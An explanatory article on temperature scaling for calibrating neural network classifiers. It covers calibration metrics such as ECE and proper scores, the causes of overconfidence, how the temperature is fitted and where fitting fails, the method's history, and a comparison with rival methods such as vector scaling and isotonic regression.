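# Temperature scaling: calibrating neural networks with one parameter, and its use in dropout variational inference

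## What does it mean for a network's probabilities to be calibrated?

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities that a trained neural network attaches to its predictions. It divides all of the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) after finding that the image and text classifiers of the time were right less often than their probabilities implied.

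A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes: photographs into cat, dog and fox, say. For each input a neural network computes one raw score per class, and these scores are its logits. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and that probability (84%) is its confidence.

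Nothing in the softmax guarantees that the 84% means anything. Its outputs are positive and add up to one whatever the network has learned. Calibration is the extra requirement that the numbers match how often the network is right: among predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

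$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

So out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

Calibration is a much older idea than neural networks. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace it to weather forecasting and reprint a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with what happened. On 15 occasions the forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so no single forecast in the table can be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

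Calibrated probabilities let people choose when to act based only on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the predicted probability of the event exceeds 4/(4+1), or 80%. If they aren't, the best threshold is somewhere else, and someone has to search for it, then search again whenever the relative harm of the two errors changes.

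(The definition above looks only at the predicted class. A stricter one would also ask whether the 11% for dog and the 4% for fox match the frequencies of dogs and foxes. Guo and colleagues worked with the weaker notion, and Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors don't always notice how much weaker it is.)

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Confidence is continuous, so a test set rarely contains enough predictions at exactly the same confidence, say 0.8371, to measure their accuracy. The usual solution is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the network is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The survey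 *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) reverses these two. The diagram alone doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, and $B_m$ standing for the predictions in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

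where acc is the fraction correct in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Take 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

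The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.13, or 13%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the imaginary network is 90% confident and 75% accurate.

Merging the three bins into one lowers the ECE to 0.11, the difference between the average confidence over all 100 predictions (0.72) and their accuracy (0.61). The predictions haven't changed, but the bottom bin was underconfident, and in the merged bin its error cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. The first of ECE's two main defects is that its value depends on the binning.

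Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that cancellation of this kind only ever works in one direction. Given unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error and can never add any. The hiding can be nearly total, too: for any choice of bins they construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.49. That case is contrived, but they also looked at a real network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After they had recalibrated it, 15 bins put its error at around 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice as high. (They squared the gaps where ECE takes absolute values, and report the same pattern for ECE.)

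Using more bins causes a different problem when data is limited. A bin with five predictions will almost never have an accuracy equal to its confidence, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and taking absolute values turns that noise into apparent error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 predictions, and computed ECE with the customary 15 bins of equal width. The scores were systematically well above zero. For ten networks, they also compared which of three correction methods scored best under ECE with which scored best under a more careful estimate of the true error. The two agreed for only three networks, while their own estimator agreed with the careful estimate for seven. Their estimator puts equal numbers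 of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an exact formula for the trade-off in models that predict a continuous quantity. His example has 5,000 test samples and a miscalibration that oscillates fifty times across the range. With few bins the oscillations cancel, and with more than 303 the noise is too great for a test whose two error rates add up to at most 10%. The formula doesn't cover classifier confidence, but the same trade-off applies there. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) still describes binned estimates as inherently biased and highly sensitive to implementation. It seems sensible to distrust a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in ECE between two methods, but probably not a difference of ten points on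 a large test set.

The other defect of ECE is that a useless model can get a perfect score, even when ECE is estimated exactly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset that is half dogs and half cats, and a model that gives every picture a 50% probability of being a dog. Half of the pictures are dogs, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. More generally, any model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero. A low ECE alone is therefore no evidence that a model can tell the classes apart, and Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting it together with a proper scoring rule.

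### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the outcome, with lower scores better. Two are in general use. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\,(p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

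In the first formula, $p_{i,y_i}$ is the predicted probability of example $i$'s true class. In the second, $y_{i,k}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class of example $i$ and 0 otherwise.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper. If the true chance of an event is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected NLL of 0.50, lower than the 0.59 for a forecast of 60% and the 0.64 for a forecast of 95%. The expected Brier scores are 0.32, 0.40 and 0.365 respectively, so the 80% forecast is again the best. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast above 50% leads to the same guess and the same expected error, so accuracy can't reveal overconfidence.

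Proper scores also distinguish the useless dog-and-cat model from a more accurate model that has the same ECE of zero. The dog-and-cat model has an NLL of 0.69, while a model that is 90% confident on every picture and right 90% of the time has an NLL of 0.33.

The NLL can penalize a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, one example whose true class got a probability near zero can dominate the NLL of a whole test set, while a single example can add at most 2 to the sum used to compute the Brier score.

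The expected value of a proper score is the sum of a calibration error, which measures how far the forecasts are from the actual class frequencies among examples given those forecasts, and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the forecasts separate the classes. In a ten-example illustration by Silva Filho and colleagues, a Brier score of 0.71 splits into 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible remapping of the model's outputs would lower the score. The refinement error is the score that remains after that remapping. This is a good argument for fitting corrections by minimising a proper score. But a change in NLL can come from either part, so one has to check which.

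### Why networks became overconfident

In 2005 there seemed to be little to correct. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of learning algorithm on eight problems with two classes each, training every model on 4,000 cases. The reliability diagrams for neural networks followed the diagonal closely, and only one of the eight problems seemed to benefit a little from correction. (They trained networks of many sizes and showed the best-calibrated one for each problem, so this is a somewhat flattering picture.)

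Twelve years later Guo and colleagues got a very different result. Their main exhibit is CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, misclassified 44.92% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. A ResNet with 110 layers, a design from 2016, misclassified only 27.83% but had an ECE of 16.53%, with an average confidence far above its accuracy. Since both networks faced the same data, this comparison is cleaner than the one with 2005. Still, LeNet and a ResNet differ in a great many ways, so Guo and colleagues went on to vary some of them one at a time:

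- **Depth.** They kept a ResNet at 64 filters per layer (a filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image) and added layers. ECE grew substantially, even as extra capacity tended to reduce classification error.
- **Width.** They kept the depth at 14 layers and added filters. ECE grew again.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy and worsened calibration, whatever the learning rate.
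- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, and by 2017 many practitioners used little or none of it. On the 110-layer ResNet more weight decay meant better calibration, and the improvement continued well past the point where accuracy was at its best.

They add that they "cannot claim causality", which is a fair caveat because these are trends on single architectures, mostly on one dataset, and they don't show what inside the network causes the miscalibration.

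Later evidence mostly agrees. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) allows a check on depth within a single network, which can make a prediction at each of its eight exits. The paper reports that on CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 65% at the first exit to 75% at the last, while ECE rises from 0.062 to 0.139, with one small dip. On weight decay, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found in its own experiments that networks with large weights tend to be less calibrated. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) says Guo and colleagues found that weight decay appreciably improved calibration with minimal effect on test error, but they reported that both too much and too little weight decay hurt accuracy.

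Guo and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which follows from training networks to minimise NLL on the training set. With two classes, let the logit gap, $g$, be the predicted class's logit minus the other's. The loss on a correct prediction is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which shrinks as $g$ grows but never reaches zero. So once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making all the gaps bigger, and nothing prevents this in a large network with little weight decay.

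A large gap can increase the loss on new data, where some predictions are wrong. The loss on a wrong prediction is $\log(1+e^{g})$, which is roughly $g$ when $g$ is large. Suppose a network gets every training example and 73% of test examples right, with the same gap on every example. At a gap of 1, its confidence is 73%, its training loss is 0.31 and its test NLL is 0.58. At a gap of 6, its test error is still 27%, but its confidence is 99.8%, its training loss is 0.002 and its test NLL is 1.62.

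Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a variant that randomly skips layers during training, on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate, and test error and test NLL both fell at once. From then on, test NLL got worse while test error kept improving, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class. Most people selected models by accuracy, so they would have picked the overconfident version.

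The mechanism explains the effects of capacity and weight decay well, because a bigger network fits its training set sooner and more completely, and weight decay keeps the weights small, which keeps the logits small. It explains much less about the effect of batch normalisation, for which Guo and colleagues gave no explanation.

Berta and colleagues later described the same process using the two parts of the error. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100, calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different epochs. Stopping at the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise that minimizes neither. In this account, repetition matters because a network can drive its training loss towards zero only on examples it has been trained on many times. That fits with reports that large models trained on their data only once are often well calibrated,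 and that fine-tuning them for several epochs tends to make them overconfident again.

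## How does temperature scaling work, and how is the temperature fitted?

With a temperature of $T$, which has to be positive, the corrected probability of class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

or softmax$(z/T)$ for short. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Temperatures above 1 soften the probabilities and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. Here is what happens to logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and fox:

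| $T$ | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

(Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. With three classes its maximum is 1.10.)

As $T$ goes to infinity, every $z_k/T$ goes to zero, so the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. As $T$ goes to zero, the gaps between the scaled logits grow without limit, and the probability of the class with the largest logit approaches 1. If several classes tie for the largest logit, they share the probability equally.

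The predicted class is the same at every temperature. If $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$, because $T$ is positive. The exponential function keeps that order, and the two probabilities have the same denominator, so $q_a > q_b$. Accuracy therefore can't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits guaranteed to preserve accuracy.

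Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for each input, but it can change the order of inputs by confidence if there are more than two classes. For example, if a network gives one input probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and another 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, it is more confident about the first. At $T = 2$ the confidences become 0.42 and 0.47, so it is more confident about the second. This matters to anyone who sends the least confident predictions to a human for review.

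Some models report only probabilities and keep their logits hidden. Temperature scaling works just as well on the logarithms of those probabilities. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, each log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every class, and the softmax ignores a shift that all classes share. So one can also raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to one:

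$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For $T = 2$ this means taking square roots. The square roots of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 are roughly 0.931, 0.343 and 0.126, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again. The only practical problem is that probabilities a computer has rounded to zero have no logarithm.

### Does a higher temperature always mean more uncertainty?

For a single input, the entropy of the corrected probabilities is $H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

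The proof that entropy rises with temperature is easier in terms of the inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/T$. Let $Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$ be the denominator of the softmax. The first derivative of $\log Z$ is the mean logit under the corrected probabilities, $\mathbb{E}[z] = \sum_k q_k z_k$, and the second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities, $\text{Var}(z)$. Because $\log q_k = \beta z_k - \log Z$, the entropy equals $\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$. Differentiating that gives

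$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}[z] - \mathbb{E}[z] - \beta\,\text{Var}(z) = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$$

or, in terms of the temperature itself, $dH/dT = \text{Var}(z)/T^3$. A variance is never negative, so raising $T$ never lowers the entropy. The variance is zero only if all the logits are equal, in which case the probabilities are uniform at every temperature.

Entropy is one of many measures of spread, and two measures can rank the same two distributions differently. Majorisation is a stricter comparison. One distribution majorises another if, for every $k$, its $k$ largest probabilities add up to at least as much as the other's. In the table above, the running totals are 0.867, 0.984 and 1 at $T = 1$, and 0.665, 0.910 and 1 at $T = 2$, so the distribution at $T = 1$ majorises the one at $T = 2$.

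A lower temperature always produces a distribution that majorises the one at a higher temperature. Mattei and Loureiro trace this result to Marshall and Olkin, who proved it in 1965 while working on a matrix problem. As $\beta$ rises, the total probability of the top $m$ classes changes at a rate equal to that total times the difference between their mean logit and the mean logit of all classes. The top classes' mean logit can't be below the overall mean, so their total can't fall. Every reasonable measure of spread, including one minus the confidence, therefore rises with the temperature.

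A temperature above 1 moves each two-class prediction towards 50%, but it can move the average over several inputs away from 50%. For example, suppose a network gives three photographs probabilities of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25 of showing a cat, so the expected share of cats is 49.7%. At $T = 2$ the probabilities become 0.91, 0.37 and 0.37, and the expected share rises to 54.7%. Anyone who uses predicted class proportions, for example to estimate how common a disease is, should therefore check how the temperature has changed them.

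### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled examples that the network doesn't train on. This is the calibration set. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. They note that it can be the same held-out set that people already use to choose training settings.
2. Run the trained network over the calibration set once, and store the logits and the true label of each example.
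3. Find the $T$ that minimises the NLL of the true labels under softmax$(z/T)$. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by that $T$.

The third step takes a fraction of a second because the network doesn't have to run again. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard optimiser.

The most important step is to fit the temperature on examples the network was not trained on. A network gets nearly all of its training examples right, so its very large logits are justified on those examples, and a temperature fitted to them would not soften new predictions. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the user guide of a Python machine learning library, warns that fitting any correction on training data pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

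The same loss that made the network overconfident can be used to correct it, because the network still makes mistakes on the calibration set, which it wasn't trained on, and a single parameter can't memorise thousands of labels. Overfitting by large networks may not be the only cause of overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which simple regression models are overconfident even without an excess of parameters.

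### Why there is one best temperature

The NLL is easy to minimise. Written with $\beta = 1/T$, for calibration examples $i = 1, \dots, n$ with true labels $y_i$, it is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Bigl(\log Z_i(\beta) - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

The derivatives of $\log Z$ from the entropy proof do all the work here too:

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_i[z] - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr) \qquad\qquad L''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{Var}_i(z)$$

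The second derivative is an average of variances, so it is never negative. $L$ is therefore convex, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. $L$ is strictly convex unless the logits are all equal within every example.

The loss is convex in $1/T$ but not in $T$, because as $T$ goes to infinity the loss rises from its minimum and levels off at $\log K$. Berta and colleagues note that it still has only one minimum in $T$, so both parameterisations give the same temperature, but optimising over $T$ is a little harder.

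At the minimum $L'(\beta) = 0$, which means that the average logit of the true class equals the average logit that the corrected probabilities predict. Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging turns this into a statement about the loss:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log q_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n H(q_i)$$

The left side is the NLL observed on the calibration set. The right side is the average entropy, which is the NLL one would expect if the corrected probabilities were exactly right. Mattei and Loureiro therefore describe the fit as a form of moment matching. If the observed NLL is higher than the expected one, the network is overconfident and $T$ has to go up.

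An example small enough to solve by hand has two classes and a logit gap of 4 on every input. The network's confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.982, every time. Suppose that it is right on 80% of the calibration set. Its observed NLL is 0.82, while its own probabilities imply an NLL of only 0.09. Dividing the logits by $T$ changes the gap to $4/T$, and the two figures agree when the confidence equals the accuracy:

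$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/T}} = 0.80 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{4}{T} = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = \ln 4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = \frac{4}{1.386} = 2.885$$

The observed and expected NLL are now both 0.50. The network still makes the same mistakes, but with 80% confidence. The correction is perfect only because every input has the same gap.

The example also gives a rough idea of how much data the fit needs. With 1,000 calibration examples, sampling error moves the measured accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, which corresponds to temperatures between about 2.7 and 3.1. Differences of that size change a network's confidence only mildly.

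### Optimisers and software

Since $L'(\beta)$ only increases, the best $\beta$ is where it crosses zero, and bisection can find that point. In the example above, suppose we know that $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At the midpoint, 0.5, the confidence would be 0.88, which is too high, so $\beta$ lies between 0 and 0.5. At 0.25 the confidence would be 0.73, which is too low, so $\beta$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such steps narrow the range to a width of about 0.001 around the true value of 0.347.

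Berta and colleagues recommend bisection over L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimiser in most existing implementations. L-BFGS uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose its next step, but they found that its choice of step size sometimes led to worse results. On a benchmark of tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees, their bisection code matched or beat the test loss of four other implementations and ran faster than all of them. However, any well-tuned optimiser should be able to solve a problem with only one parameter.

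Scikit-learn added temperature scaling fairly late, in *Version 1.8* (2025). In *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, virchan, one of the two programmers who wrote the code, says the library's maintainers wanted evidence that a new method was useful before they would add it. The effect of temperature scaling on models other than neural networks was largely unknown, and benchmarks by David Holzmüller, one of Berta's co-authors, and his collaborators provided that evidence. The scikit-learn release highlights recommend temperature scaling especially for problems with many classes, because the library's other calibration methods handle each class separately and need extra parameters for each.

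With scikit-learn's default settings, temperature scaling can change a classifier's accuracy. The library splits the data into several parts and trains a separate copy of the classifier for each split. It fits a temperature to each copy on the data that the copy hasn't seen, then averages the copies' probabilities. Each temperature preserves the predictions of its own copy, but the average can favour a different class from the one the original classifier would have chosen. The early tests checked that accuracy stayed the same and kept failing, and virchan spent weeks debugging them. To apply one temperature to one finished model, users have to wrap the model in a FrozenEstimator and supply separate calibration data.

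### When the best temperature is zero or infinite

The fit fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The true class then has the highest logit in every example, so the NLL keeps falling as $\beta$ rises and has no minimum. The best temperature approaches zero, where the corrected network would be 100% confident in every prediction.

When a network gets every calibration example right and the fit drives $T$ toward zero, the calibration set is usually too small, although a $T$ near zero would be right for a network that never errs. A network with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of getting 100 calibration examples all right, and less than a 1% chance with 500. If $T$ is almost zero, a single later mistake makes the NLL extremely large. This failure is more dangerous than it looks because it increases the confidence of a network that was probably already overconfident.

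Mattei and Loureiro suggest two remedies besides collecting more data. One is to require $T \geq 1$, which prevents the corrected network from being more confident than the original but also means that temperature scaling can no longer correct underconfidence. The other is to regularise the fit slightly, which they mention Berta and colleagues do with a form of Laplace smoothing. Laplace smoothing generally means adding a few imaginary observations to the real ones. Suppose the network with a logit gap of 4 classified all 100 calibration examples correctly. With one imaginary mistake added, $4/T = \ln 100$, so $T$ is 0.87, which is below 1 but well above zero.

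The opposite failure is also possible in principle. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves that if the logits of the true classes are on average no higher than the logits of all classes, the best value of $1/T$ is zero. The best temperature is then infinite, and every prediction becomes uniform. This follows from $L'(0)$, which is the average logit minus the average true-class logit, and which has to be negative for the loss to fall at all as $\beta$ rises from zero. A network in this state does no better than guessing on the calibration set, at least where its logits are large, so ignoring it is a sensible response. (Mattei and Loureiro state that one misclassified example is enough to guarantee a unique best temperature, and they overlook this case.)

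### Matching confidence to accuracy instead

Minimising NLL isn't the only way to choose $T$. Clarté and colleagues propose a method that they call expectation consistency: pick the temperature at which the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_k q_{i,k} = \text{accuracy}$$

The average confidence falls steadily as $T$ rises, so bisection works here too. The average can't go below $1/K$, although Clarté and colleagues write that it falls to zero. A solution therefore exists only if the accuracy is above $1/K$, the level of random guessing, and below 100%, so this method also fails when the calibration set has no errors.

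With two classes one can see exactly how the two criteria differ. Let $g_i$ be the logit gap of example $i$, let $c_i$ be its confidence after scaling, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{NLL:} \quad \sum_i g_i\,(c_i - a_i) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{expectation consistency:} \quad \sum_i (c_i - a_i) = 0$$

Minimising NLL and expectation consistency both match confidence to accuracy, but NLL gives more weight to predictions with large gaps. If all gaps are equal, as in the example with a gap of 4, the weights make no difference and both methods give $T = 2.885$. Suppose instead that half of the inputs have a gap of 2 and an accuracy of 70%, and the other half have a gap of 6 and an accuracy of 90%. Minimising NLL gives $T = 2.64$ and confidences of 68.1% and 90.6%, so the confidence is closer to the accuracy on the inputs with the large gap. Expectation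 consistency gives $T = 2.55$ and confidences of 68.7% and 91.3%, which average 80%, the overall accuracy.

The difference is about as small on real networks. Clarté and colleagues compared the methods on eight image classifiers, of which these four are representative:

| Dataset and network | $T$ from NLL | $T$ from matching | ECE before | ECE after NLL fit | ECE after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
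| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG-A2 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

Expectation consistency had an equal or lower ECE on all eight, but the difference was never more than half a percentage point, and the Brier scores were almost identical. These differences are too small to choose between the two methods, given how much ECE depends on the binning.

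Clarté and colleagues found larger differences in simulations, where they trained logistic regression on labels generated by a rule they chose. When the labels followed a logistic curve, the two methods' ECEs differed by only about 0.01 percentage points. When the true probability was always 0, one half or 1, and there were 20 training examples per input dimension, the two temperatures differed by about 30% and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. They argue that minimising NLL amounts to assuming that a softmax generated the labels, so it does worse when this assumption is badly wrong.

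They also offer a theoretical argument for expectation consistency. A Bayesian predictor that knew how the data were generated, and averaged over everything it didn't know, would have an average confidence equal to its accuracy. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition, and expectation consistency imposes it on a network that lacks it. But the condition is much weaker than calibration, because it only requires an ECE of zero with a single bin, where overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Minimising a proper score like the NLL seems the safer default, though the choice hardly matters for an ordinary image classifier.

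### Where the method came from

The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics. A physical system at temperature $T$ is in a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, and the softmax with a temperature is the same formula with $-z_k$ as the energy of class $k$. At high temperatures the probability is spread over many states, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the state with the lowest energy.

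The method has been used in statistics since at least 1958. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox multiplied the log-odds of two-class forecasts by a factor $\beta$ and fitted it to the outcomes. He wanted to test forecasts rather than correct them. A $\beta$ of 1 is consistent with good calibration, and a $\beta$ below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. When $\beta$ is above 1, he wrote, the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". Medical researchers still use versions of his test to check models that predict patients' risks.

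In 1999 John Platt used a similar formula to convert the scores of support vector machines into probabilities. These models separate two classes with a boundary and score each input by its distance from that boundary. Platt computed the probability from the score $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$ and fitted $a$ and $b$ to labelled data. Silva Filho and colleagues note that this formula is exactly right if the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and both classes have the same variance. Temperature scaling drops the offset $b$, replaces $a$ with $1/T$, and uses the same $T$ for any number of classes.

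Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the softmax temperature popular among neural network researchers in 2015, when they used it to train small networks to imitate the probabilities of large ones. A high temperature made the large network's small probabilities big enough to learn from. Language models now use the same parameter to control how random their text is. In 2017, Guo and colleagues took the temperature from the neural network literature and fitted it to held-out labels. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it to calibrate probabilistic models, and were apparently unaware of Cox's test.

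## How does one parameter compare with methods that have more?

A single temperature either softens all of a network's predictions or sharpens all of them. It can't soften predictions of "cat" while sharpening those of "dog", and it can't fix a network that is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 60%. Methods with more parameters can make corrections like these, but they may also fit the noise in a small calibration set.

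### The rival methods

Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by predicted probability and replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed there. If events given a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 happen 70% of the time, every later prediction in that range becomes 0.7. Isotonic regression also assigns one value to each bin, but it chooses the bin edges from the data and never gives a higher prediction a lower corrected value. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages over many ways of drawing the bins, giving more weight to those that explain the calibration data better.

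All three methods correct one probability at a time. With more than two classes, the usual approach is to fit a separate correction for each class against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to one. This can change which class has the highest probability, and therefore the accuracy.

Vector scaling and matrix scaling work on the logits instead, as temperature scaling does. Before the softmax, they replace the logit of class $k$ with

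$$\text{vector:}\quad a_k z_k + b_k \qquad\qquad \text{matrix:}\quad \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j + b_k$$

and fit the new parameters by minimising NLL. Vector scaling has one factor and one offset per class. Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class, so that a high logit for dog can lower the probability of fox. It needs $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes, which is 110 for CIFAR-10, 10,100 for CIFAR-100 and about a million for ImageNet. As Silva Filho and colleagues point out, this is like adding another fully connected layer to the network, and it can overfit like one.

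*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration. It applies the matrix scaling formula to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, so it also works for models that have no logits. The method is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probability vectors. If the probability vectors that a model predicts for each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, Bayes' rule gives exactly the method's formula.

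### The comparison from 2017

Guo and colleagues tested every method above except Dirichlet calibration on 19 combinations of dataset and network, 15 of them with images and four with news articles or film reviews. They fitted the methods on held-out sets of between 872 and 25,000 examples, and measured ECE with 15 bins on separate test data. Here are eight of the 19 results, in per cent, with the lowest ECE in bold:

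| Dataset and network | None | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 | **0.54** |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | **1.26** | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 5.46 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | **1.86** | 2.23 | failed | 4.36 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | **1.85** | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 4.12 |
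| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | **1.74** | 4.29 | 1.84 |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | **3.60** | 5.52 | 4.98 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | **0.66** | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews in 5 classes, TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 | **1.65** | 2.61 |

On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the ECE with one parameter. Vector scaling did almost exactly as well with 200 parameters, but took at least a hundred times as long to fit. Guo and colleagues noticed that the factors vector scaling learned were nearly the same for every class, so it amounted to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling left the network worse calibrated than it was without correction.

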